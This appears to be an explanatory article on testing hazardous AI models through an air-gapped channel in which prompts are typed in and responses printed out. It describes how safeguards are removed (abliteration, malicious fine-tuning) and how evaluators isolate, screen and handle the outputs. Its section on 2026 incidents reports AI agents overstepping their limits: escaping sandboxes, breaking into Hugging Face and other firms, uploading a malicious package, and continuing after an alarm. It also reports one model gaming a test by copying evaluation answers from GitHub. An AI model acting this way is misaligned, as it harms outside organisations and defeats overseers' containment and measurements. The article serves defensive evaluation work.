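# Evaluating dangerous AI models through a sealed channel: typed prompts, printed responses and expert screening

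## What a sealed channel is and why it is built

A sealed channel is a procedure for questioning an AI model whose answers may be too dangerous to publish. The model runs on a computer with no network connection. A person types each prompt, and each response leaves the room only as a printout. Staff scan the pages into text, and qualified reviewers decide what other people may see and in what form. The procedure suits tests of language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) in fields such as biology, chemistry and computer security, where a correct answer could help someone do serious harm.

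Such an answer poses an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A wrong answer mostly wastes the time of whoever tries to use it, so a better model produces more information that needs to be contained. Testers cannot simply avoid the subject, because much of biology is dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that helps a vaccine laboratory fix a failed experiment may give the same help to someone who intends harm.

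A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it can watch for misuse and ban accounts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. As CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, users can run such a model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards, chiefly its training to refuse harmful requests. Testers sometimes do this for an evaluation, and the result is called a safeguards-removed model. It is the most obvious candidate for a sealed channel because it will try to answer whatever anyone asks.

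A search found no published study that used the whole typed, printed and rescanned chain. Parts of the procedure have a documented history, notably the deliberate removal of safeguards and the screening of results before publication. The order of the steps and the division of labour are based on reasoning about the design.

### One question, from approval to release

To test whether a safeguards-removed model can do the work of an experienced laboratory biologist, a team can give it a laboratory protocol with one mistake in it, describe the bad result and ask what went wrong. OpenAI uses questions of this kind, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 52 protocols with three questions on each. Biologists with doctorates wrote the protocols from procedures that they had used themselves and that do not appear online.

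A subject expert writes the question and a marking guide that lists what a correct answer must contain. A second expert, who had no part in writing the question, then approves it or sends it back. This approver judges whether the answer is worth having and whether the team has already agreed what it will do with an alarming one. After approval, the author prints the question on a numbered sheet, and nobody changes the wording again.

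An operator takes the sheet into the room with the model and types the prompt into a computer behind an air gap, meaning that it has no network connection to other systems. Before the operator submits the prompt, a colleague checks the screen against the sheet, because a mistake in a unit or a chemical name would change the question. Such a mistake is a transcription error, a difference between the original text and its copy introduced by typing or scanning. The operator prints the model's response on a printer connected to the computer by cable, and the log records the model's version, its settings and the number of pages.

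A custodian, who keeps track of the paper, signs for those pages and takes them to a scanner. The scanner sends the images to a separate computer, also without a network connection, where software converts them to text. An assistant checks the text against the printed pages and corrects any errors. Graders with the relevant training then mark the response against the guide. Up to this point, nobody outside the controlled setting has read any of the response.

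Qualified reviewers then decide what may leave the controlled setting and in what form, a step called release screening. They might release the full text, a redacted version, only a score, or nothing. If the protocol concerned an ordinary cell culture, the full text may well be harmless, but if it concerned a dangerous pathogen, whoever commissioned the test might receive only a mark of correct or incorrect and a line on how sure the graders were. The custodian locks up or destroys the pages.

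A small team could give several of these jobs to the same person, but two separations still seem worth keeping. The person who writes a question should not decide whether it is too dangerous to ask, because authors are poor judges of their own questions. A researcher who hopes to publish a striking result should not decide whether it is safe to print.

### What each step protects

Release screening protects the public from hazardous text. Printing the responses helps a little, because someone has to handle every page, but a working recipe for a poison is as dangerous on paper as on a screen. Without competent reviewers, the recipe would still reach the outside world after some delay.

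The hardware provides most of the protection against theft of the model's weights. The air gap stops a thief from copying them over the network. Typing the prompts avoids the need for a memory stick, which could carry files out, and the printer is far too slow to output billions of numbers. How much this protection matters depends on the model. The original weights of an open-weight model are already public, as are many altered copies. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the public model repository Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files whose owners advertised them as uncensored or without safeguards. A thief would gain little from one more uncensored copy, but more from a copy that specialists had trained further in a hazardous subject. OpenAI did not release the altered weights from the study by Wallace and colleagues.

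A sealed channel also protects the test questions, because a prompt typed into an isolated machine stays in the room instead of going to a company that hosts the model. Questions that reach the web may enter the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. A good question on a dangerous subject can also be hazardous, because it shows a reader which step is difficult and what failure there looks like. Reviewers therefore have to screen the questions as well as the answers, or the published test set will reveal information that the team withheld from its results.

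The air gap is also meant to protect outside systems from the model's actions. This matters for models that work as agents, which run commands and use websites as well as write text. CBS News mentions the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A model with no connection cannot reach anyone else's server, however capable it is. Typing prompts and printing responses add little risk to outside systems, unless someone scans a printed program and runs it elsewhere.

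A team with only one of these worries would not need the whole procedure. Researchers who ask a freely available model hazardous questions need good reviewers much more than a printer, and the reverse is true for a company that asks a secret model harmless questions. The whole procedure makes sense when the answers are hazardous and the model is also worth stealing or able to act. Deliberately training a model to be dangerous creates that combination.

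### Why researchers make models more dangerous on purpose

Testing the released version of a model mostly measures how well it refuses. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models and scored how consistently each one refused. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100. It scored about 3 after abliteration, a technique that finds and cancels the patterns in a model's weights that it uses to identify harmful requests. CBS News, which reported the results, adds that the tools are free and that abliterating a small model takes minutes.

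The 97 therefore reflected a layer of training that any user could delete. The 3 also needs careful interpretation because, as CBS News points out, the benchmark records only whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. A model can comply with every request and still be wrong about chemistry. An expert has to obtain and read the answers to find out whether they are any good, and obtaining them creates hazardous text. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a way to compare safety-trained and unrestricted versions routinely, so that the results can inform decisions about open release. Its worked example puts multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry to Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

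OpenAI went further before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues set out to build the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could train an existing model further but could not build one of this quality from scratch. Their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, had two parts. One part removed refusals through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired outputs, in this case answers that complied with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of these requests and maintained its performance on a general science benchmark.

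They then trained the model in the hazardous subject. For biology, they gave it a web browser and public and internal question sets, including one on unwritten laboratory know-how. They also used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For computer security, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

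Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have given a misleading picture of its biological capabilities. On a test requiring long written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version exceeded the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. The altered version stayed below the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on the test of unwritten know-how and lower on the other internal biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests and found the altered version about level with o3 and, with browsing, some 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight competitor.

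OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses when it gives novices meaningful uplift towards creating known biological threats. Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's ability to do a task. The comparison with o3 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

On professional-level security challenges, the altered model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. In simulated networks requiring a longer attack, every model failed completely unless the testers supplied hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores.

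Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their results understate what the rival open-weight models could do, because they did not give those models the same training. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skill. They also warn that a series of releases, each only marginally more capable than what is already available, could together carry open models past a dangerous level. The most useful finding for the design of a sealed channel is that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. A model behind an air gap cannot browse the live web, so a sealed test of the same model would have missed part of what OpenAI measured.

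The Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5, a pair of fully open models released in October 2026, used an easier method, abliteration, to remove refusals. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team tested abliterated copies alongside the release candidates wherever the scenario involved a malicious user, to confirm that dangerous capabilities were absent regardless of the model's willingness to help. The testers worked by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and their findings informed the release decision. Outside evaluators also had early access, including Spiez Lab, a Swiss federal laboratory, for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

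The abliterated models wrote weapon recipes that looked realistic, but none had enough detail for someone to build a weapon at home from the recipe alone, and none added to what is already on the web. Xu and colleagues attribute the gaps to "concept collapse". If they mean damage from abliteration itself, the test understates what a more careful attacker could extract. OpenAI's team had guarded against this problem by checking general performance after removing refusals. The threat model was also narrow, covering only a moderately skilled person working at home, so it left out the fabrication of biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues argue that such tests matter less for a medium-sized model than for the most capable ones. That seems reasonable for Apertus, but the favourable verdict on weapons does not cover biological ones.

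Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, evaluated several open-weight models for biological risk in 2026 and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, described removing safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She also said that information is one small step towards an attack, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026), a Crimson Flare report on models without safeguards similarly cautions that practical knowledge, equipment and specialist skills would still be necessary.

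Few developers appear to adapt their testing to these conditions. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were designed largely for closed models and don't account for the distinct risks of open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. One family was evaluated with all four of the approaches they propose, and most were evaluated with none.

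### The 2023 hackathon and the missing comparison

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt, at MIT in 2023, to measure what a model reveals once its safeguards are removed. The 17 participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played would-be bioterrorists who openly sought the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose that virus because present-day immunity makes a new pandemic from it unlikely. Each participant questioned both the ordinary version of Llama-2-70B, at the time the largest model with public weights, and an "uncensored" version whose fine-tuning had cost about $200. They could also search the web.

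The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the uncensored version nearly always tried to help. Participants had one to three hours, and none gathered everything needed to obtain the virus, though one came very close. They lost a good deal of time to false citations and invented facts. When the organisers tested the uncensored version themselves, they could get all the key information for a complete route in under an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore the wrong answers. Extra training on virology papers, which cost the organisers about $20, made no appreciable difference.

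Critics objected that the study had no group working with a search engine alone. This is a serious objection, because uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it, and the hackathon measured only the first. The organisers' own tests strengthen the objection, because a person who can spot the false answers and knows what to ask next may not need the model. Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They claimed that a model lets non-experts assess quickly whether an idea is feasible, that ease affects what people attempt, and that later models would be better at this and make fewer mistakes. This answers the complaint that everything is already online, but it does not supply the missing measurement, and the forecast about later models needs support from outside the experiment. The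 hackathon showed only that the safeguards on a leading open model could be removed for the price of a cheap flight, and that the resulting model would discuss almost anything.

RAND (2024) made the comparison that the hackathon lacked, between biological attack plans produced with and without language models, and found no statistically significant difference in their viability. It noted that the models' troubling outputs generally mirrored information already available. It had not measured how far the models of the time fell short of what an attacker would need, and it advised continued monitoring. By July 2025, however, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

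The hackathon is also a small, documented case of release screening. Gopal and colleagues chose the published excerpts to avoid information hazards, withheld the detailed chat logs and blacked out the key steps in their diagram of routes to the virus. Readers with a legitimate interest could ask for more, and the team would judge each request separately. This is a simple form of managed access, in which only vetted users get hazardous data or tools, under stated conditions. The screening covered only what the public would read, and the 17 participants had already seen the uncensored model's answers unscreened.

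## Isolating the machine that runs the model

A sealed channel needs a computer that can send nothing out except what it prints. The parts are ordinary, and most of the work is finding the connections that people forget. The set-up steps are based on general computing practice and reasoning about what could go wrong. The evidence on failed isolation is much better, because several AI developers had to explain such failures in 2026.

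### Choosing the hardware and loading the weights

The hardware needed depends on the model's size. Models commonly store each weight in two bytes, so Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its weights, and the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, needs about 810. A good desktop graphics card can hold the small model. The large one needs at least eleven data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory used to generate text. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the 810 gigabytes to roughly 200, but this compression changes the model slightly and can lower its scores. A team that compresses a model to fit its machine should first compare the compressed and original versions on harmless questions.

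The machine also has to be in the room. Many people who run large models rent computers from a cloud provider, but customers can only use those computers through a network. If a model needs several servers, private cables can connect them, as long as the cables connect nothing else. Every extra server adds ports that someone has to check, which is a reason to test a smaller model when that would answer the same question.

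The team downloads an open model's weights on a connected computer and carries them to the isolated machine on a new drive. Before and after the move, someone computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the team has the developer's file. That file can still be unsafe to open, because some older file formats can carry code that runs when the software loads the weights. A format that holds only numbers is preferable.

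If the team removes a model's safeguards itself, the altered model has no published hash to match. The team should do this work on the isolated machine if it can, because any other computer it uses keeps a copy of the model. This is realistic for abliteration, which takes minutes on a small model. Malicious fine-tuning like that of Wallace and colleagues needs far more computing power, and the training machines then need the same protection as the test machine.

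Even with the right file, the software may run the model badly. Language models need each prompt in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's text begins, and may give poor answers if the layout is wrong. Graders could mistake this fault for a lack of dangerous knowledge. The team can check for it by asking the original model the same harmless questions on a connected computer and on the isolated one. The answers may be worded slightly differently if the computers use different types of chip, but they should be equally good.

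Drivers and other software have to arrive on a drive too. Each update would bring another drive into the room, so it seems better to install everything at once and then leave the machine unchanged. Missing security updates, which would be a serious problem on an office computer, matter less on one that nobody can reach from outside.

### Removing connections and controlling the room

Once the files are in place, a technician removes the network and wireless cards. This is safer than switching them off in the settings, because software could turn them back on. Some circuit boards have wireless chips soldered in place, so it is easier to buy a machine without them. Many servers also contain a small separate controller that lets administrators operate the machine over a network even when the main system is off, and someone has to block its port. Office printers often have their own storage and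 wireless connection, and connecting the computer to a wireless printer would break the air gap.

Removing this hardware closes the ordinary electronic routes, though faint physical signals may still pass between machines that stand close together. The easiest way to steal the weights is then to carry them out. The small Llama model fits on a cheap memory stick and the largest fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the lock on the door provides much of the protection that a firewall would provide elsewhere. The team can block every port that the keyboard, screen and printer do not use, and keep the drives used to bring files in. Phones stay outside, because a photograph of the screen bypasses both the page count and the reviewers. If anyone can download the model, only the answers are secret, so the ban on phones probably matters more than the blocked ports.

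An entry log records who came in, when, with whom and what they carried. Together with the operator's count of printed pages, it lets the team trace each page to a session. It cannot stop a theft, but it narrows the list of suspects and may deter someone who knows a colleague will read it. The log should be kept on paper or on a separate device, because anyone who can tamper with the model's computer could also edit a log stored there. Requiring two people in the room at all times takes a lot of staff time. It seems justified if the weights are secret or the answers could contribute to mass casualties, but excessive for most other tests.

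Hazardous text is hard to erase from a drive. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of its location, and the contents remain until they are overwritten. Solid-state drives also have spare areas that ordinary overwriting can miss. A team can avoid much of this problem by encrypting the drive before any hazardous text reaches it. At the end of the project, the team destroys the key, which makes the remaining data unreadable, and shreds the drive if the contents warrant it. Early encryption also protects the data if the drive breaks during the project, when overwriting may no longer be possible.

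Disposal is still necessary when the weights are open, because the drive may hold every prompt and response. The printer and the scanning computer may also have copies. But a team that destroys everything cannot rerun a disputed question. It could keep one encrypted drive in a safe, with the key in another building, until reviewers have accepted the results.

### How a sandbox differs from an air gap

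Developers often contain a model in a sandbox, an isolated software environment in which the model can run programs without affecting other systems. The underlying computer can stay on a network while software controls which requests may pass, so a sandbox works only if this software is configured correctly and has no exploitable fault. An air gap does not depend on such software because the computer is not connected to any network.

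A sandbox with no general internet access is still not fully isolated if it keeps a few connections for its own administration. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the connections in its training and testing environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is asking for access). It then set AI agents to attack these environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the restrictions. A machine that can reach one approved service is only as isolated as that service, so a sealed channel can't allow even a connection used only to store the log.

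### What went wrong in 2026

OpenAI's July incident began with a test of hacking ability. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the company was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, where agents try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The models left their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reports differ on how many services were compromised. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports four in total, based on OpenAI's revised disclosure, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports Hugging Face and four others.

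The models were running without their usual safeguards because, as Business Standard explains, OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox. A team that removes a model's refusals and tests it through a sealed channel likewise relies on containment instead. OpenAI's test was not physically disconnected from the internet and relied on software alone to keep the models from reaching it.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies, Infocom reports. The models did not have to break out of their test environment, because a testing partner had left it connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic.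 In August, Meta confirmed a comparable breach by its Muse Spark model after a similar error.

In these cases, everyone assumed the isolation was in place, but it wasn't, and nobody had checked. An air gap makes this mistake less likely because a person in the room can look for a cable or a wireless card. A wrong setting in another organisation's testing service is much harder to notice.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real targets outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which had support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on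 computer security. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

An internet connection can also spoil the measurement. Infocom mentions that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of its test environment and copied evaluation answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An air gap prevents a model from looking up answers, though the model may still have memorised them in training.

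OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after it had strengthened its defences. A model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within about a quarter of an hour, and an employee acknowledged it about three minutes later, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report. The automatic shutdown then did not work as expected, and staff were confused about whether to end the run. Despite the prompt detection, the agent carried on until staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

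### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI began to change its research systems soon after the July incident and described the changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company first stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what work could resume. Under the new controls, compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.

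A broader rule followed on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it would train its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds, without live internet access. It based the decision on the current state of monitoring, internet security and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Business Standard reports that the restriction will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

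The models practise in what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large collection of saved and indexed web pages where they can browse, search and use applications without accessing real websites. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the September model found a way out of this offline world. The saved web did not contain the model by itself. The barrier around it had a configuration error, and OpenAI added more barriers before resuming training on 1 October.

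A team could also restore some of the browsing ability that a model loses in a sealed channel by copying a library of papers and web pages on to the isolated machine and letting the model search it. The result would depend on how well the team had guessed what an attacker would look for.

OpenAI's training system is still not fully air-gapped. According to ynet, the company says it cannot disconnect the infrastructure completely because it needs outside connections to run and supervise its experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes several layers of containment. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one) separate its work from the hardware, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing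 alone.

OpenAI's attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. They did find ways out of virtual machines, according to ETV Bharat. This suggests that the layers of defence are more reliable together than individually, though the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own defences.

Anthropic made a similar change before OpenAI's October announcement and ended live internet access in all its internal tests, ynet adds.

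### The open letter and the cost of disconnecting

In October 2026, researchers in AI and computer security published an open letter asking for AI models to be disconnected from the internet by default. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories at its release. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) reported more than 400, and Infocom later counted 499, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

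The signatories of the letter, which has no legal force, want organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to begin with an air gap. If an organisation does connect such a model, they say, it should limit the model's permissions according to how unpredictable its behaviour is. They also propose an international body that would set containment standards and receive companies' reports of failures, which would later become public.

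The letter's argument applies only partly to a sealed channel, because it concerns models that can attack computers, and the 2026 incidents involved agents with tools. An operator who types a biology question and prints the answer gives the model no tools, so the model has no ordinary way to send a network request even if a cable is connected. The incidents strongly support using an air gap in tests of hacking. In a written biology test, the stronger reasons for an air gap are to prevent theft of a specially trained model and to keep its answers in the room.

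The main objection to air gaps is their cost. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a Lowyat.NET report that relays his comments, also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer. The engineer thought the public underestimates how hard it is to isolate these models, but considered the problem tractable.

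Adler's objection is persuasive for training, which occupies whole data centres and needs constant attention from people who work elsewhere. It is much weaker for a test of a few hundred questions on one machine, where the operator has to sit at the keyboard anyway. Containment by software is also expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

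Better software is also unlikely to remove the need for physical separation soon. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from an American non-profit, predicts that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. The security experts Alspach interviewed after the July incident thought tests of the most capable hacking models may need a fully closed environment. A team can put practice targets inside such an environment, as OpenAI did with simulated networks for gpt-oss, but it has to build them first. Tests that depend on the behaviour of live websites would lose some realism.

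### Who can run a model this way

Anyone with a model's weights can build an isolated machine to run it. For open-weight models, this includes universities and small non-profits as well as governments, although many of them cannot afford the hardware that the largest models need.

Outside evaluators cannot load a closed model on to an isolated machine because its weights are private, so the developer would have to host the test. It could prepare an isolated machine on its own premises, load the model and admit the evaluators with their questions on paper.

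This arrangement protects the weights but leaves the questions less protected, because the evaluators type them into a computer owned by the company under test. They would need an agreement on who keeps or destroys the computer's storage afterwards. They would also have no published hash to confirm that they are testing the right model. The developer could compute a hash in front of them and another for the version it releases, but the evaluators would have to take the second one on trust. A secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read, might reduce this dependence on the developer.

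Only the developer could supply a copy of a closed model with its safeguards removed, and it might reasonably refuse to make one. Even an ordinary copy may behave differently from the commercial service, which can include separate filters that block hazardous questions or answers. If the hosted machine lacks these filters, the test fairly represents what a thief could do with stolen weights but would overstate what a paying customer could get through the service.

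## Typing prompts in, printing responses and scanning them back

Text crosses the air gap twice in a sealed channel, first when the operator types a prompt and again when staff scan the printed response. Both steps can introduce transcription errors, and the second also creates physical copies of hazardous text. Medical researchers and archivists have measured copying errors for decades, though apparently never in a test of an AI model. The rules for handling the paper have no such measurements to support them and are based on reasoning about what could go wrong.

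### Why a person types the prompts

Copying prompts from a memory stick would be quicker than typing them and would introduce no mistakes, but someone who plugs one in to load 200 prompts could also copy every answer onto it and leave. The stick could also bring in malicious software. A wired keyboard without its own storage sends only keystrokes, and only as fast as someone can type. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, timed about 168,000 volunteers copying sentences and found an average of about 52 words a minute, or roughly 260 characters, since the study counted every five characters as a word. At that speed, it would be hard to enter a large program without a colleague noticing.

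A drive can still be a better choice than typing if it never leaves the room. The team might use one to load a long list of prompts before testing starts, under the same rules as the drive that brought in the weights. This suits prompts that contain a genetic sequence or a ten-page protocol, which a typist would probably get wrong. It is less suitable if the team revises its prompts often, because each revision means bringing in another drive. For a few hundred short prompts, typing seems manageable and leaves less to guard.

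### Approving and freezing the prompt list

The team should settle the whole list of prompts before the first session. Each prompt has a numbered sheet that states the model's settings and how many times the operator will enter the prompt. The author and the approver sign the sheet. One copy goes to the operator and another goes into a sealed envelope, which the supervisor opens after the test.

Freezing the wording matters for safety because a small change can turn an approved question into a request for something much more specific. It also matters for measurement. If the team rewords a question until the model answers it, or asks it twenty times and keeps the best response, the score no longer measures how the model handles the original question. A team may have good reason to test what a persistent attacker would get from twenty attempts, but it should then specify twenty attempts on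 the sheet and report all the results.

Conversations are harder to set in advance, since a real attacker would choose each question based on the last answer. The team can approve some follow-up questions beforehand, such as one for the operator to ask if the response leaves out a temperature. Alternatively, the approver can sit in the room and sign each improvised prompt before the operator types it. That is more realistic, but the approver has to decide quickly after reading something alarming. A fixed limit on the number of follow-ups would help.

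### How often people mistype

Typists correct most of their mistakes. Dhakal and colleagues cite older studies in which typists who were not correcting their mistakes had error rates of 1.0 to 3.2 per cent, which would mean 20 to 64 errors in a prompt of 2,000 characters. Skilled typists in those studies added or left out letters more often than they typed the wrong one. In a laboratory protocol, leaving out a character can do more damage than a misspelling, because a 100 mistyped as 10 still looks normal on the screen.

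Clinical research has the largest body of evidence on the errors that remain. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. Single entry, in which one person types the data once, left errors in 0.29 per cent of fields. Double entry, in which two people type the data independently and someone resolves the differences, left errors in 0.14 per cent. A field is one answer on a form, such as a date or a weight, so these rates do not convert directly into errors per character.

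On average, double entry produced about half as many errors as single entry. Its error rate also varied less, never exceeding 33 errors per 10,000 fields, while single entry ranged from 4 to 650. The main benefit of double entry may be to prevent the occasional very bad result. However, few of the papers were controlled studies, and Garza and colleagues suspect that research teams with low error rates were more likely to publish them.

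In a Danish study, *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) compared single and double entry of the same questionnaires from 200 randomly chosen hip-replacement patients. Across about 21,600 tick-box fields, single entry left eight errors and double entry left one. Of 297 handwritten number fields, single entry got two wrong and double entry got one wrong. These errors are too few to separate the methods, but the rate is far higher than for tick boxes. A prompt full of concentrations and times is probably more like the handwritten numbers.

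Typing accuracy can depend more on the people doing the work than on the method. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that, across four sites using the same double-entry system, the share of data affected by typing errors ranged from 0.015 per cent to 2.12 per cent. A laboratory supervisor corrected all of these errors, which brought the recorded error rate to zero. But double entry only catches errors where the two entries differ, so any error that both typists made would remain.

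The best figures for running text, which is closer to a prompt than a medical form is, come from the German Text Archive, a collection of historical books. *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*, by Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken, describes how 22 proofreaders checked 7,208 pages that pairs of typists had transcribed independently. The proofreaders found 830 transcription errors in about 9.9 million characters, or one in roughly 12,000. At that rate, double-keying would leave about one error in every six prompts of 2,000 characters. An operator with a clean modern printout should do better, because the archive's typists were not native speakers and were often reading old German type, in which u looks like n and b looks like h. But the proofreaders may have missed some errors. Of those they found, 124 involved punctuation, spaces or line breaks, which hardly matter in a novel but can matter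 in a prompt, where a misplaced decimal point could change a dose tenfold.

### How to check what the operator typed

People are rather bad at comparing a screen with an approved sheet, which is the obvious way for a colleague to check the typing. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4 to 30 per cent for human inspection in other fields. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) asked 412 students, randomly assigned to different methods, to find and correct errors planted in the entries for 20 data sheets. Double entry was substantially more accurate than checking by eye, reading aloud alone or reading aloud to a partner. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry and often much more accurate than reading to a partner.

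The students who used double entry still made some mistakes, in every case because they had made the two entries match each other but not the original sheet. Some also added new errors in the process. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a new person might resolve the mismatches. In a sealed channel, a third staff member could do this by checking the signed sheet, while simple software on the isolated machine shows where the two typed versions differ.

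Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how the team will use the results. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. It recommends double entry because it reduces errors far better than the alternatives, but finds that the corrections had little effect on the trials' conclusions about infection rates or how well the drug worked. Scattered errors tend to have little effect on an average over many patients, and the same would be true of an average score over several hundred prompts. But if a developer's decision to release a model could depend on the answer to a single question, one error in that answer could change the decision.

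Checksums would catch more errors than double entry and require less typing. A checksum is a short code, calculated from a text, that reveals changes to it. The author's computer prints one beside each line of the approved prompt. The isolated machine calculates its own from what the operator types, and a mismatch shows which line to correct. The author has to avoid characters that the operator cannot easily type, such as curved quotation marks or the Greek letter in the symbol for micrograms. A checksum cannot detect a mistake that was already on the sheet when the approver signed it.

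### Printing and storing the responses

Each page should carry the session number, the prompt number and its place in the response, such as "page 2 of 5", with a clear mark at the end of the final page. Without that mark, a response cut short at the model's length limit can look as though someone has removed the last sheet. The software should print this information, because an operator numbering pages by hand may repeat a number.

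One copy of each page is enough for most tests. If two graders need to read at the same time, the custodian can make a second copy, mark it as copy 2 and record who has it. An unmarked photocopy is a serious problem because nobody will notice if it disappears. Between readings, the pages stay in a locked cabinet inside the controlled area, and a register records each removal and return. Spoiled sheets need the same care, because a page that jams in the printer may contain the most hazardous paragraph of the response, and people tend to throw such pages in the nearest bin.

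The machines may also keep copies. The computer can leave a file in its print queue after the page has printed, and an office printer may store the page on its drive. A basic printer without a drive is better because switching it off normally clears its working memory. Scanners and text-recognition programs can leave page images in temporary folders, so the scanning computer needs the same early encryption as the model's computer. The team should remove the storage from any leased machine before returning it.

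The printed pages are destroyed after the reviewers have decided and the time for disputes has passed. Strip shredding is inadequate because a patient person can reassemble the strips. Cross-cut shredding followed by burning or pulping is safer. Two people should check the page numbers against the register before shredding, because nobody can count the pages afterwards.

### What printing removes

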